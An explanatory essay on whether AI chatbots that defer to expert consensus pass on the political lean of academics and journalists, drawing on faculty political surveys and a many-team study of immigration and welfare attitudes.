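# Whether an AI that defers to expert consensus inherits the politics of the experts

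## What it means for an AI to defer to experts

When people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about medicine, economics, crime or climate, the chatbots usually defer to experts, giving the answer that most specialists in the field would give. Users want this on most subjects, but it raises a difficulty on politically contested ones. Academics and journalists in the United States are on average to the left of the public, and their writing makes up much of the text that AI systems learn to treat as reliable. If those politics helped to shape what the specialists agree on, a chatbot that repeats the consensus also passes on the politics as if they were evidence, whereas it is right to repeat a consensus that the evidence settled.

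One example of the difficulty is the long debate among social scientists over whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Theory allows either answer. In their research review, *Immigration and Redistribution*, Elsner and Concannon (2020) explain that natives may become less willing to pay for benefits as the population grows more diverse, or may want more generous benefits as insurance against the risks that immigration brings to the labour market. Either answer has political uses. A "yes" helps those who want less immigration and is awkward for anyone who wants both open borders and a generous welfare state, a conflict sociologists call the Progressive's Dilemma.

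### Three ways to answer

An AI system could start from the raw data. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues, 2022) examines how much results vary when researchers do this. Seventy-three research teams received the same immigration figures and surveys from 31 countries, taken between 1985 and 2016, on whether government should provide pensions, health care, help for the unemployed and the like. Each team designed its own test of the claim that immigration lowers support for such provision. A little over half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams' written conclusions also varied. Of 89 conclusions (some teams gave two), 54 rejected the claim, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data could not test it. Rejecting the claim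 generally meant that a team had found no clear effect, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

An AI system that ran its own analysis would in effect be the seventy-fourth team. Its estimate would depend on dozens of small choices about variables and samples, and the user could not tell from one result how much another competent analyst's might have differed.

The system could go to the published studies instead. Elsner and Concannon report virtually no correlation between immigration and redistribution across countries, but they suspect that hard-to-adjust-for differences between countries hide the relationship. Studies that compare places or periods within one country tend to find that immigration reduces support for redistribution, by amounts that vary a good deal with the setting. Cavaillé and Van der Straeten (2022) cover much of the same research for Europe in *Immigration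 and Support for Redistribution* and conclude that scholars do not yet understand enough to settle the matter.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as support for redistribution. Cavaillé and Van der Straeten show that Europeans who dislike immigration are more likely to deny that government owes the unemployed a reasonable standard of living, yet their views on reducing income differences are similar to other people's. In Britain, the share of people who wanted cuts to means-tested benefits, which go only to people with low incomes, rose from 15% in 1989 to 44% in 2009, while support for redistribution in general held roughly steady. Someone who answers from the studies therefore has to decide which research designs to trust and which survey question measures the kind of support at issue.

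The last and much shorter route is to repeat what experts have concluded. In another review, *The Political Effects of Immigration*, Alesina and Tabellini (2022) state that immigrants "often, but not always" provoke a backlash that includes lower support for redistribution among natives. A system can find that sentence, or remember many like it, and answer "often, though not always". This is deference, which means adopting a conclusion because experts hold it, without weighing the underlying evidence oneself. The system defers to expert consensus, a position that most recognised specialists on a question hold or that their official bodies state as settled. It finds that consensus in authoritative text, the writing to which people and machines give extra weight as reliable: journal articles, official reports, established news and encyclopedias.

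The consensus on immigration and welfare is loose at best, since two of these reviews lean towards "yes" and the third reaches no conclusion. In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip reports the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that ordinary people should suspend judgement in such cases. If the specialists cannot find the answer, an outsider has even less reason to trust his own attempt. A deferring AI that followed this advice would tell the user that the experts disagree, because a confident answer either way would misreport their views.

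Reporting what experts think is also different from agreeing with them. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether immigration lowers support for welfare, from secondary questions about the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. An AI that says "reviews often find a decline" is answering a secondary question, and its statement can be true even if the reviewers are mistaken. If it goes on to say "immigration lowers support", it is answering the primary question itself, and any error the experts have made becomes part of its own claim.

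### Why deference usually pays

Nobody could check more than a small fraction of what they believe. In *Epistemic dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and calls the list virtually endless. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, relates Hardwig's explanation that the world is too vast, and a person's time and intellect too limited, for anyone to gather all the evidence. An AI system reads faster than a person, but analyzing a question afresh still takes far more computation than recalling a sentence.

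Deference is also often more accurate. The usual argument, which Worsnip sets out, is that a non-specialist who weighs the experts' view against the evidence has to rely on his own less reliable judgement of that evidence, so his conclusion is likely to be less accurate than theirs. The argument weakens as AI systems come to match specialists at analysis. It still has some force, because the experiment by Breznau and colleagues suggests that even a competent specialist working alone reaches only one of a wide range of possible results, and a consensus can combine many.

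Pooling experts' opinions helps only to the extent that the experts think for themselves. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Worsnip reports a reply by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that real experts do at least some checking of one another's work, so each further expert usually adds some evidence.

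Philosophers disagree about whether the experts' verdict should replace one's own reasons or be weighed heavily alongside them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) defends the second view for people who rely on AI systems, and its account carries over to AI systems that rely on people. Lange argues that users should defer strongly by default but hold back under certain conditions, such as when the question lies outside the authority's field or when there is evidence that the authority "exhibits systematic bias or recurring errors". Whether an AI should defer to a politically lopsided profession depends on that last condition. The profession's politics raise the suspicion of systematic bias, but someone still has to establish whether the bias exists.

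A system also needs a way to recognise experts. Worsnip distinguishes people who have the public status of experts from people who have a record of being right. Status is easy to see but does not guarantee reliability, which is hard to check without already knowing the answers. Language models appear to respond to status. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) describes tests in which models answered problems in mathematics, law and medicine after seeing an answer endorsed by someone of a stated rank. It reports that endorsements of correct answers helped more as the rank rose, for instance from medical student to board-certified physician. Endorsements of wrong answers by senior people also did more damage, and left the models more confident in their mistakes. These were exam-style questions, so the result does not establish how models treat authority on political subjects.

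### How a model picks up the consensus

Developers build a model in two stages, and many systems add a third step when they answer.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, a little better each time. Nobody marks the statements in the text as true or false. An answer that many documents give in similar terms becomes likely, while a rare or very recent one starts out less likely.

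In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good replies, ratings of its attempts and written rules. The model learns which of its possible replies people prefer. The developer can reward accuracy, caution or agreement with recognised sources more directly at this stage than at any other.

In retrieval, the system looks up documents when answering a question, adds extracts from them to the question, and bases its reply on what they contain. The choice of documents matters a great deal because the reply moves towards whatever they support.

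In The Climate Brink's *Consensus machines* (2025), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather argues that language models are "consensus machines". The consensus inside a model is the answer that its training text and later training have made most likely, and he notes that it "isn't a vote of experts". He expects scientific journals, major newspapers and government reports to carry extra weight, and hopes that this will draw a divided public back towards shared facts. He offers that as a general observation and does not measure it.

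### Lean, skew and confound

A group's political lean is the difference between its members' average political position and the public's. Skew is a systematic error in the group's stated conclusions that runs in one political direction. A group can have one without the other. If nine in ten immigration researchers wanted more immigration but designed fair tests and published whatever they found, they would have a large lean and no skew. A politically balanced profession could still produce skewed conclusions, for example if its funders paid only for studies likely to please one party.

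Skew also differs from ordinary disagreement. The 73 teams' results fell on both sides of zero, and such scatter makes any single study unreliable without pushing the whole literature to one side. The reviews lean towards the answer that is awkward for the left. That counts against the simple idea that researchers' politics determine what a field concludes, though a different set of researchers might have reported a larger decline.

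A confound is a third factor that produces a pattern one would otherwise credit to the cause under study. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) asked whether researchers' opinions on immigration affected their estimates. Sociologists and economists may differ in their politics, but they also learn different statistical methods, so a gap between the estimates of pro-immigration and anti-immigration researchers could come from training. Borjas and Breznau therefore adjusted for discipline. With expert consensus, the worry is that the experts' politics are the confound, and that readers credit the agreement to evidence when shared politics produced some of it.

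### Questions of fact and questions of value

"Does immigration reduce support for welfare programmes?" is an empirical question because observation could in principle answer it, even if the effect is hard to measure. "Should the country admit more people?" is a value question, because two people who agree on every effect of immigration can still weigh those effects differently. Worsnip gives the examples of an economist, who may know which policies maximise national income without having special authority on whether to maximise it, and a climate scientist, who has no particular expertise in what the living owe to future generations. Philosophers dispute whether there are experts on moral questions, and any such experts need not be the people who know the facts.

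Official statements often combine empirical claims with value judgments. For example, a professional association might write, "Since immigration does not weaken the welfare state, governments should open more legal routes." The first half is an empirical claim that the association's members may be well qualified to judge. The second half also depends on a premise about what governments ought to want, which the members' research does not establish. A model that defers to the whole sentence adopts a policy preference because of expertise that covers only the empirical claim.

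A single word can also convey a political judgment, less visibly. Borjas and Breznau write that social scientists consider public support for social programmes an indicator of "social cohesion". Someone who favours a smaller welfare state could accept every number in their paper and still object to this label, because it makes a fall in support for government spending sound like social breakdown. A model that learns from such papers also learns the label.

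### From the experts' politics to the model's answer

Several steps separate a researcher's political views from a chatbot's reply. Those views may influence which questions the researcher studies and how they analyse the data. Reviewers and editors then decide which results appear in journals, and journalists decide which to report. Review authors, professional associations and government bodies condense the published work into statements of what is known in the field. Developers train models on the papers, the news and the statements, and a model then produces a few sentences for a user who asks about immigration and welfare.

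Skew could enter at any of these steps, and a later step could remove it, as when a hostile reviewer catches a slanted analysis. We cannot tell what happened at later steps from the politics of the people at the start.

One explanation for why a left-leaning profession might hold a consensus that suits the left is that politics shaped the consensus. On this account, researchers, journals and associations went easier on results they liked, and the model inherited the resulting consensus. Worsnip notes that it would be naive to think political orientation never biases experts, and that some people distrust climate science because they believe its institutions favour researchers who affirm climate change.

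On the second account, evidence shaped both the consensus and the politics. People who study a subject closely learn things that change their opinions, and a party that rejects well-supported findings loses the sympathy of the people who know them best. Hagendorff (2025) takes this side in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. He observes that training a model to be truthful often means aligning it with "the best available evidence or expert consensus", and that denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right. An honest model will then look left-leaning simply because it does not repeat falsehoods.

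For climate and vaccines his case is strong. But his phrase treats evidence and expert consensus as interchangeable, which is disputed on a question like immigration and welfare, where careful analysts disagree over the same data. The two accounts may also each be right about different fields, or about different parts of the same field. They look the same to a user because in both cases the experts lean left, their consensus suits their politics, and the model repeats it.

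## The politics of academics, journalists and expert bodies

Researchers measure the politics of American academics mainly by surveying them, looking up their party registration, or tracing their political donations. Each method shows more academics on the left than on the right, but estimates of the gap vary widely. Shaw and Siddiqi (2026), in *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?*, reviewed 24 studies for Heterodox Academy, a group that argues for a wider range of viewpoints in universities. The ratios of liberals to conservatives they quote range from 2:1 to 82:1. Some of that spread reflects real differences between fields, such as anthropology and economics, but much of it depends on whom the researchers counted and how.

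### Asking academics

The Higher Education Research Institute (HERI) at the University of California, Los Angeles, runs the broadest surveys. In 2016–17 it surveyed more than 20,000 full-time teachers at four-year colleges and weighted their answers to represent such teachers nationally. About 60% called themselves liberal or far left, 28% middle of the road and 12% conservative or far right, almost the same split as three years earlier. In the 2022–23 survey, 56% were on the left and 13% on the right, but too few colleges took part for HERI to weight the results, so the small drop may not mean anything. By comparison, only 25% of Americans consider themselves liberal, according to a 2025 Gallup report that Shaw and Siddiqi cite.

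The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, surveyed a more select group in 2024. For *Silence in the Classroom*, Honeycutt (2024) emailed 112,510 academics at 55 universities, including most elite private universities and many states' leading public ones. Only 5.6% (6,269 people) replied. About 62% of respondents were Democrats, counting independents who lean that way, and 13% were Republicans. On a separate question about ideology, 59% placed themselves on the left and just under 17% on the right.

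Such a low response rate is a problem because people's willingness to answer may depend on their politics. In a 2007 survey that Shaw and Siddiqi regard highly, Gross and Simmons went back to people who had not replied and found them slightly more conservative than those who had. If the same is true of other surveys, they undercount conservatives by an unknown amount.

The wording of the answers matters too. *Ideology in the Classroom* (Wright, Hecht and Saxe, 2025) surveyed research-intensive universities, with a 7% response rate, and found that 72% of respondents were liberal and 10% conservative. That gap is much wider than the one FIRE found at broadly similar institutions. Some of the difference may be because FIRE's options included "slightly liberal" and "slightly conservative", while the categories Wright and colleagues published do not.

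Only one study in the review found more conservatives than liberals. In that study, a survey of state colleges that Florida's legislature ordered in 2022, 25% of the teaching staff who replied called themselves conservative and 16% called themselves liberal. The faculty union had told its members to ignore the survey, which may have made liberals less likely to reply.

### Looking up party registration

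Voter records include people who don't answer surveys. In *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) matched the payrolls of 33 flagship state universities to voter files. In 24 of the states, people register with a party. In the other nine, the researchers used recent voting in Democratic or Republican primaries instead. At the average flagship, 41% of the faculty were Democrats, 12% were Republicans and 18% were neither. The remaining 29% were not registered to vote, including foreign citizens who are ineligible.

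The Democratic share of the faculty was on average only about five points above that of the state's registered voters. This probably understates the gap, because the faculty figure appears to include unregistered professors, while the state figure covers only registered voters. Among registered faculty, 57% were Democrats and 17% were Republicans.

People who write about professors' party registration usually quote the ratio of Democrats to Republicans, which leaves out everyone who belongs to neither party. Shaw and Siddiqi report that of 12,372 tenure-line professors at top-ranked universities in 30 states, 48.4% were Democrats and 5.7% were Republicans, a ratio of 8.5:1. About 46% belonged to neither party, so the ratio alone could mislead a reader into thinking that about 89% of the professors were Democrats.

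The overall ratio of Democrats to Republicans at these universities depends heavily on the politics of that 46%. If they favour the Democrats by 8.5:1, as their colleagues do, the overall ratio is also 8.5:1. If they split evenly between the parties, the totals become about 71% Democratic and 29% Republican, a ratio of 2.5:1.

### Following the donations

The political scientist Adam Bonica devised a score that places political donors on a left–right scale according to the candidates they give to. The national average is zero, and negative scores are to the left of it. Baum and colleagues found average scores of −0.89 for Democratic faculty, −0.75 for faculty without a party and −0.17 for Republican faculty. Faculty donors without a party therefore resemble the Democrats, and even the Republicans are slightly to the left of the national average.

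*Politics of the professoriate* (Chin, Ortega and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern at the public universities of an unnamed state. Unaffiliated professors there may vote in either party's primary, and those who vote in one tend to choose the Democratic primary. So the 46% probably leans Democratic too. But donation and primary records don't show the leanings of professors who neither donate nor vote in primaries.

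In a study commissioned by FIRE, Primo used Bonica's scores to examine faculty at the same 55 universities as FIRE's survey. Over a quarter of the faculty had a score, and in 2024 faculty were four to five times as likely to donate as the average American. The typical donor's score was close to those of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the most left-wing members of Congress, and hardly any donors were conservative. The average score was −1.02, compared with −1.14 for Sanders, according to the Washington Examiner's *College faculty are ‘only slightly less left-leaning’ than Bernie Sanders* (2026).

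Faculty who donate to campaigns are not a random sample of their colleagues. Baum and colleagues report that 40% of Democratic faculty donate, compared with 27% of Republican faculty. At the average flagship, where 41% of faculty are Democrats and 12% are Republicans, those rates would produce a ratio of about 5:1 among donors, compared with 3.4:1 among all faculty. In Times Higher Education's *Harris takes lion’s share of university staff campaign donations*, the sociologist Jennifer Heerwig adds that the disclosure records omit gifts below $200 and moderates who give nothing. Primo's results are best read as describing the politically active minority. He asks whether that minority has an outsized role in running universities and designing courses, but does not answer the question.

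Findings from Florida show how much the measured politics of academics can depend on the method and the population studied. Owens and Woodworth (2026), in *Are Florida's Universities Echo Chambers?*, found that 51% of Florida residents' political donations went to Republican committees, while university employees' donations went heavily to Democratic ones. Yet the state's survey of college teachers found more conservatives than liberals. The two studies cover different institutions, and the donation figures include staff who do no teaching or research.

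### Why the ratios run from 2:1 to 82:1

The table sets some of these results side by side.

| Whom the researchers measured | Left or Democrat | Neither | Right or Republican | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time teachers at four-year colleges, 2016–17 survey | 60% | 28% | 12% | 5:1 |
| Faculty at 55 leading universities, 2024 survey | 62% | 24% | 13% | 5:1 |
| Faculty at 33 state flagships, voter records | 41% | 47% | 12% | 3.4:1 |
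| Tenure-line professors at top universities in 30 states, voter records | 48% | 46% | 6% | 8.5:1 |
| Harvard faculty, 2022 survey | 82% | 16% | 1.5% | 56:1 |
| Harvard faculty, 2025 survey | 63% | 27% | 10% | 6:1 |

Both ends of the range are unreliable. The 2:1 ratio comes from an earlier FIRE survey in which only about 2% of the people invited took part. The 82:1 ratio comes from the Harvard student newspaper's 2022 survey and seems to be a rounding error. Shaw and Siddiqi's table lists 82.46% liberal and 1.46% conservative, or 56:1, and the higher figure appears to treat the conservative share as exactly 1%. Even the 56:1 ratio is based on at most seven conservatives among 476 respondents, so seven more would have cut it roughly in half.

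Researchers have also concentrated on the places where the lean is strongest. Eight of the 24 studies covered a single elite institution, and another seven covered top-ranked or research-intensive ones. Several left out business and other professional schools, and some counted only professors on the tenure track. HERI's surveys cover ordinary colleges and all subjects, which is one reason they show a smaller imbalance. The surveys that Shaw and Siddiqi consider most rigorous, HERI's three and FIRE's from 2024, found ratios of roughly 4:1 or 5:1. That is the best single estimate for American academics as a whole. Even by that estimate, conservatives are a small minority of academics, which they are not in the general population.

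### Differences between fields and places

A particular consensus comes from experts in one or two fields, so a national average is of limited use for judging it. In the 30-state registration data, Democrats outnumber Republicans by 42:1 in anthropology, 27:1 in sociology and English, 9:1 in biology, 4.5:1 in chemistry and 3:1 in economics. In a 2021 survey of social scientists that Shaw and Siddiqi include, 94% of anthropologists placed themselves on the left and under 1% on the right, compared with 68% and 13% of economists.

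Sociologists and economists both study whether immigration weakens support for welfare. A model that takes its answer from sociology journals defers to a profession with very few Republicans. If it relies on economics journals instead, it defers to a profession that is still to the left of the public but much closer to it. A review by the economists Alesina and Tabellini found that immigrants often reduce support for redistribution.

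Fields with fewer Democrats still have few Republicans. Baum and colleagues found that the Democratic share at state flagship universities ranged from 35% in engineering to 63% in history, but Republicans did not exceed 15% in any field. Engineering and history differ mainly in how many people have joined neither party. In the state that Chin and colleagues studied, 29% of registered computer scientists were Democrats, compared with 58% of the social work faculty, and Republicans made up less than a fifth of every large department group.

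Faculty politics also vary by region and type of institution. The Democratic share of faculty at flagship universities ranged from 21% at the University of Idaho to 57% at the University of California, and only the University of Wyoming had more Republicans than Democrats. Among donors, Primo found the widest range of views at Southern flagships and the narrowest at many Ivy League and West Coast universities. Religious and military colleges are among the least left-leaning, but researchers have rarely studied them.

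### Changes over time

At Harvard, the share of surveyed faculty calling themselves liberal fell from 82% in 2022 to 63% in 2025, and the conservative share rose from 1.5% to 10%. Professors keep their jobs for decades, so hiring can hardly explain a change of that size in three years. Either professors had begun to describe themselves differently or different professors were answering, and we cannot tell which from a student newspaper's survey of a few hundred volunteers.

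Chin and colleagues have better data on change, because they followed the whole faculty of one state's public universities, about 17,000 people at a time, from 2014 to 2024. Among registered professors, the Democratic share fell by 6.8 points to 45% and the Republican share fell by 4 points, while the share with no party rose by 10.6 points. The Democratic share fell most among political scientists, by almost 15 points. More than half of the change came from people joining and leaving the profession, and the rest came from individuals who changed their registration.

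This does not mean that professors moved to the right, because those without a party still gave more money to Democrats than to Republicans in every election year, although the gap narrowed in 2024. Chin and colleagues interpret the trend as fading enthusiasm for parties, but say professors may also have become warier of declaring a party in public. Democratic registration in the state's most highly educated neighbourhoods fell by less than two points over the same decade, so the change among professors did not just reflect a change among educated people in general.

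### Journalists

The Newhouse School at Syracuse University surveyed 1,600 American journalists online in early 2022. Just over 36% identified as Democrats, 3.4% as Republicans and 52% as independents. The Washington Times (2023) reports that a 2022 poll found that 27% of the public were Democrats and 26% were Republicans.

Democrats outnumber Republicans among journalists by more than 10 to 1, but this ratio, like the faculty ratios, is easy to misread because most journalists claim neither party. Some may call themselves independent because their job requires them to appear impartial, and the label does not show which way they lean.

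The survey belongs to a series that began in 1971, and *The American Journalist Under Attack* (Willnat, Weaver and Wilhoit, 2026) compares the results across five decades. According to Mediaite's *Study Finds That Just 3.4% of American Journalists Are Republicans*, 35.5% of journalists in 1971 were Democrats, 25.7% were Republicans and 32.5% were independents. By 2022 the Democratic share was almost the same, but the Republican share had fallen sharply and the independent share had grown. The Washington Times puts the Republican share at 18% in 2002 and 7.1% in 2013, although the Newhouse School's summary implies a somewhat higher number for 2013. When the survey asked where newsrooms most needed more diversity, 22% of journalists mentioned politics.

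### Expert bodies

National academies, medical associations and government advisory committees write many of the statements that people treat as a field's official view. Surveys of professors are only a rough guide to the politics of these bodies' members. Among registered voters at flagship universities, Baum and colleagues found tenured professors six percentage points more likely than assistant professors to be Democrats. Professors at elite universities also lean further left than those at other universities. An academy that elects distinguished professors from elite universities may therefore have a smaller share of conservatives than the average faculty.

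A body of doctors or engineers may be more politically mixed, since medicine is among the fields with the most Republicans at flagship universities, and many doctors and engineers work outside universities. Civil servants who write official reports are recruited separately. These general patterns are no substitute for counting the political affiliations of the people who drafted a particular statement.

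All the figures so far come from the United States, where most political disagreement is between two parties. An international scientific panel includes experts from countries with different parties, and someone who would vote Democratic in America might be a moderate conservative at home. American registration ratios therefore cannot establish the political lean of such a panel, or of the foreign research that models also learn from.

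### Why academics lean left

The origin of academics' political lean helps to show whether they formed their politics before or after studying the evidence. Liberals who choose academic careers young already hold their political views when they begin studying their subject.

There is good evidence that political sorting starts early, at least among students. Baum and colleagues followed undergraduates at one selective flagship university and found that those who arrived as liberals took more courses with Democratic instructors. The pattern was more than twice as strong in advanced courses as in introductory ones. Since professors start out as students, such sorting could carry a field's politics from one generation to the next.

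The students also moved left during college. Among those who answered the university's survey more than once, the liberal share rose from 61% to 69%. To test whether instructors were responsible, Baum and colleagues compared students who took the same course under different teachers. Taking about three more courses with Democrats made a student 0.4 points less likely to end up a registered Democrat, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The results rule out an increase in that likelihood of more than about half a point.

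These findings count somewhat against the idea that learning a field's evidence turns people liberal. If it did, students of some subjects would probably shift much more than others. But the liberal share held steady or rose in every major, and students in departments with many Democratic instructors shifted no more than other students. The findings come from only one university, though, and undergraduates learn only a little of what a specialist knows, so doctoral study could have a stronger effect.

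Education alone does not explain the lean either. Graduates are more Democratic than other Americans, but Baum and colleagues found a gap of about six points between flagship faculty and voters who probably had a college degree. Family background may contribute. Shaw and Siddiqi cite research showing that academics are 12 to 25 times as likely as other people to have a parent with a PhD, and that few come from rural and working-class families, which tend to be more culturally conservative.

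Conservatives may also avoid or leave academia because they expect a hostile reception. In Honeycutt's survey, nearly three-quarters of academics said a liberal would fit well in their department, but only one in five said so of a conservative. Among conservative faculty, 55% reported hiding their political views at least occasionally to keep their jobs, compared with 17% of liberals. Honeycutt argues that people judged a "poor fit" at universities are usually not admitted, hired or promoted.

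His survey measured opinions, though, and a professor who expects a conservative to fit in badly might still vote to hire one. Showing discrimination would require evidence about decisions, such as whether committees treat equally qualified applicants differently according to their politics. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a conservative graduate who decides against a doctorate because sociology looks unwelcoming will look the same in the statistics as one who was never interested.

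Political pressure on hiring comes from the right as well. In 2023 Texas A&M University offered the journalist Kathleen McElroy a job leading its new journalism programme. Members of its governing board and alumni groups objected to her earlier work on diversity and race, and she withdrew. The university later paid her $1 million to settle the dispute. Such pressure would tend to reduce the leftward lean.

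Another explanation is that the parties changed while academics stayed much as they were. Federal Election Commission records show that university employees gave around 40% of their political donations to Republicans from 1984 to 2000. By 2021 the figure was below 10%, and for professors it was about 5%. Academic hiring cannot account for a similar shift among scientists and engineers at ten large energy companies, who gave about half their donations to Republicans in 2008–12 but about a tenth in 2018–20.

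The shift came as Republicans were losing confidence in science. In the 1980s they were more likely than Democrats to tell the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, that they had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community. By 2021, 65% of Democrats said this, compared with 32% of Republicans. Scientists who once donated to both parties may have stopped donating to the one whose leaders dispute climate research or vaccines.

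This explanation fits the timing of the change in donations, but it cannot explain the whole lean, because surveys found academics to the left of the public by the middle of the twentieth century, long before the change. It is also the explanation that most supports deferring to experts, since under it researchers could have reached their conclusions first and chosen their party afterwards. But the donation records show only that scientists stopped giving to Republicans, and many could have done so because of immigration, religion or the party's leaders rather than findings in their own field.

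## Whether political views change what researchers and journalists produce

A profession's political lean can skew its consensus only if its members' politics change the work they produce. In *Political Diversity Will Improve Social Psychological Science* (2015), the psychologists José Duarte, Jonathan Haidt and four colleagues explained how that might happen in their own field, where conservatives are rare. They argued that even honest researchers who share a political outlook tend to find the same questions interesting, define their terms in ways that seem neutral to them, and look hardest for flaws in results they dislike.

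Findings about prejudice can depend on which groups researchers ask about. Psychologists had long reported that conservatives were more prejudiced than liberals, but they had mostly asked about groups that liberals favour, such as ethnic minorities. When later researchers also asked about groups on the right, such as evangelical Christians, they found that liberals disliked those groups about as much as conservatives disliked the groups that liberals favour. Political views can also affect how researchers measure a belief. Duarte and colleagues criticised one study for counting people as deniers of environmental reality partly because those people doubted that an ecological catastrophe was coming soon, which is a forecast rather than an established fact.

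Uneven scrutiny is harder to see from outside. In a field where nearly everyone votes the same way, a flawed finding that suits their politics may last for years because nobody has much reason to attack it. But a young researcher can also make a name by overturning a popular result. Individual examples cannot show which effect is stronger, because a critic can pick the worst ones. A better test is to give researchers with different politics the same question and data.

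### The immigration experiment

Borjas and Breznau used the many-team study of immigration and welfare, which Breznau had helped run, as such a test. Their data cover 158 researchers in 71 teams. Before the analysis began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, fewer than 8% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0.

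Each team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect of immigration on support for social programmes, then extended it as the team thought best. The teams submitted 1,253 estimates of how much public support for government provision changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. An estimate of 0.01 means that the share of people in favour rises by one percentage point.

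Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members had chosen 5 or 6, and anti-immigration if at least one member had chosen 1 or 2. They required only one member for the anti-immigration label because so few researchers held such views, and even then only nine teams qualified.

| Team's view of immigration | Teams | Estimates | Average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams |
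|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 575 | 0.014 | +0.027 |
| Moderate | 31 | 544 | −0.008 | – |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | 134 | −0.019 | −0.057 |

The average estimates fall in the order one would expect if politics affected the results, but the raw gap of 0.033 between pro- and anti-immigration teams is small compared with the spread of all estimates. A tenth of the estimates were below −0.071 and another tenth were above 0.052.

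The groups differed more in their extreme results. In *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), Borjas and Breznau report that 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were both in the lowest tenth and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates. Each percentage represents about 16 estimates, because the anti-immigration teams submitted far fewer estimates overall. Moderate teams produced more than half of the extreme negative results.

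The study's main result adjusts for the teams' academic disciplines, statistical skill, experience with the topic and size, which widens the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams to 0.085 (standard error 0.031). If politics made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Two such teams estimating how the same one-point rise in immigration affected public support would differ by 8.5 percentage points. But in their own article about the study in City Journal, the researchers called the average impact small.

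### How design choices could carry politics into the results

An analyst who wants to test the effect of immigration must choose how to measure it, and could easily defend using either the share of residents born abroad or the number of people arriving each year minus those leaving. A country with many long-settled immigrants and few newcomers scores high on the first measure and low on the second.

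Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five decisions of this kind:

- whether to measure immigration as a total or as a yearly flow
- whether to combine attitudes to pensions, health care and other programmes into a single score
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for people in the same country and year resembling one another
- whether to include every country in the survey
- whether to include the 2016 round of the survey.

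None of the five decisions mattered much on its own. The teams used 58 combinations of them. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest average results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. Borjas and Breznau calculated that the combinations account for 68% of the adjusted gap, or 54% when they measured each team's politics by the proportion of its members on either side.

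These percentages probably overstate the role of the five decisions. Borjas and Breznau scored each combination of decisions by averaging the estimates that used it. If only one team used a combination, its score is that team's average. If a sixth decision led that team to an extreme result, the method would still attribute the result to the five.

The original analysis of the experiment found that researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. Borjas and Breznau say they reached a different result because the original analysis held the teams' design choices constant. If politics influences results by influencing design, comparing only teams with the same design removes that effect. This is a sound reason not to adjust for design choices, but it does not show that politics had an effect.

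The participants also graded one another's designs without knowing who had proposed them or what results they had produced. Designs from moderate teams scored highest, followed by those from anti-immigration teams and then those from pro-immigration teams. Strong views may have led teams to use worse methods, or graders may have preferred designs close to the one they already knew, since all the teams had started by reproducing a finding of no effect. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional design may give a more accurate result.

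The authors also cannot tell whether anyone chose a design to reach a particular answer, because the teams did not record the analyses they tried and dropped. The authors suggest an innocent explanation: researchers have limited time and stop looking once they have a result that makes a good story. A researcher who favours immigration and one who opposes it would then stop at different results, and both could honestly believe they had followed the data.

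### The dispute over the adjustment

Two German sociologists, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), soon challenged the result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the published numbers but argued that these depend on three questionable decisions by Borjas and Breznau. The most important decision concerns the adjustment for discipline.

That adjustment compares each team with others that had the same mix of disciplines. Borjas and Breznau used narrow categories, such as three-person teams of mainly sociologists led by a political scientist. Four teams were alone in their categories, so their 80 estimates could not affect the gap, though they still counted toward the total of 1,253. Those estimates contradicted the hypothesis, and when Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories so that they could affect the gap, it was no longer statistically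 significant. The gap also became indistinguishable from zero when Auspurg and Brüderl calculated the outcomes and weighted the estimates as the original analysis had.

Auspurg and Brüderl object, too, that the gap is clear only after the adjustment. Statisticians call this pattern suppression, and an invented example shows how it can arise. Suppose that pro-immigration teams report estimates 0.04 higher than anti-immigration teams in the same discipline, but that sociologists' methods give results 0.05 lower than economists' methods do. The averages would then be:

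| | Anti-immigration teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Sociologists | −0.05 | −0.01 |

If nine in ten pro-immigration teams are sociologists and nine in ten anti-immigration teams are economists, both sides average −0.005. The raw gap is zero, and the 0.04 difference that politics makes in each discipline appears only when teams are compared within the same discipline.

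Suppression can hide a real effect, but a faulty adjustment can also make an effect appear where there is none. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a post on the blog Stats and Society, quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's view that suppression is rare and often indicates a badly specified model unless theory gives a reason to expect it. Differences in training are a good reason to adjust for discipline, but according to the post, Borjas and Breznau do not explain why discipline should have masked the gap. By contrast, Statistical Horizons, which teaches statistics courses, says suppression can happen more often than people expect and warns against choosing adjustments by looking at raw correlations.

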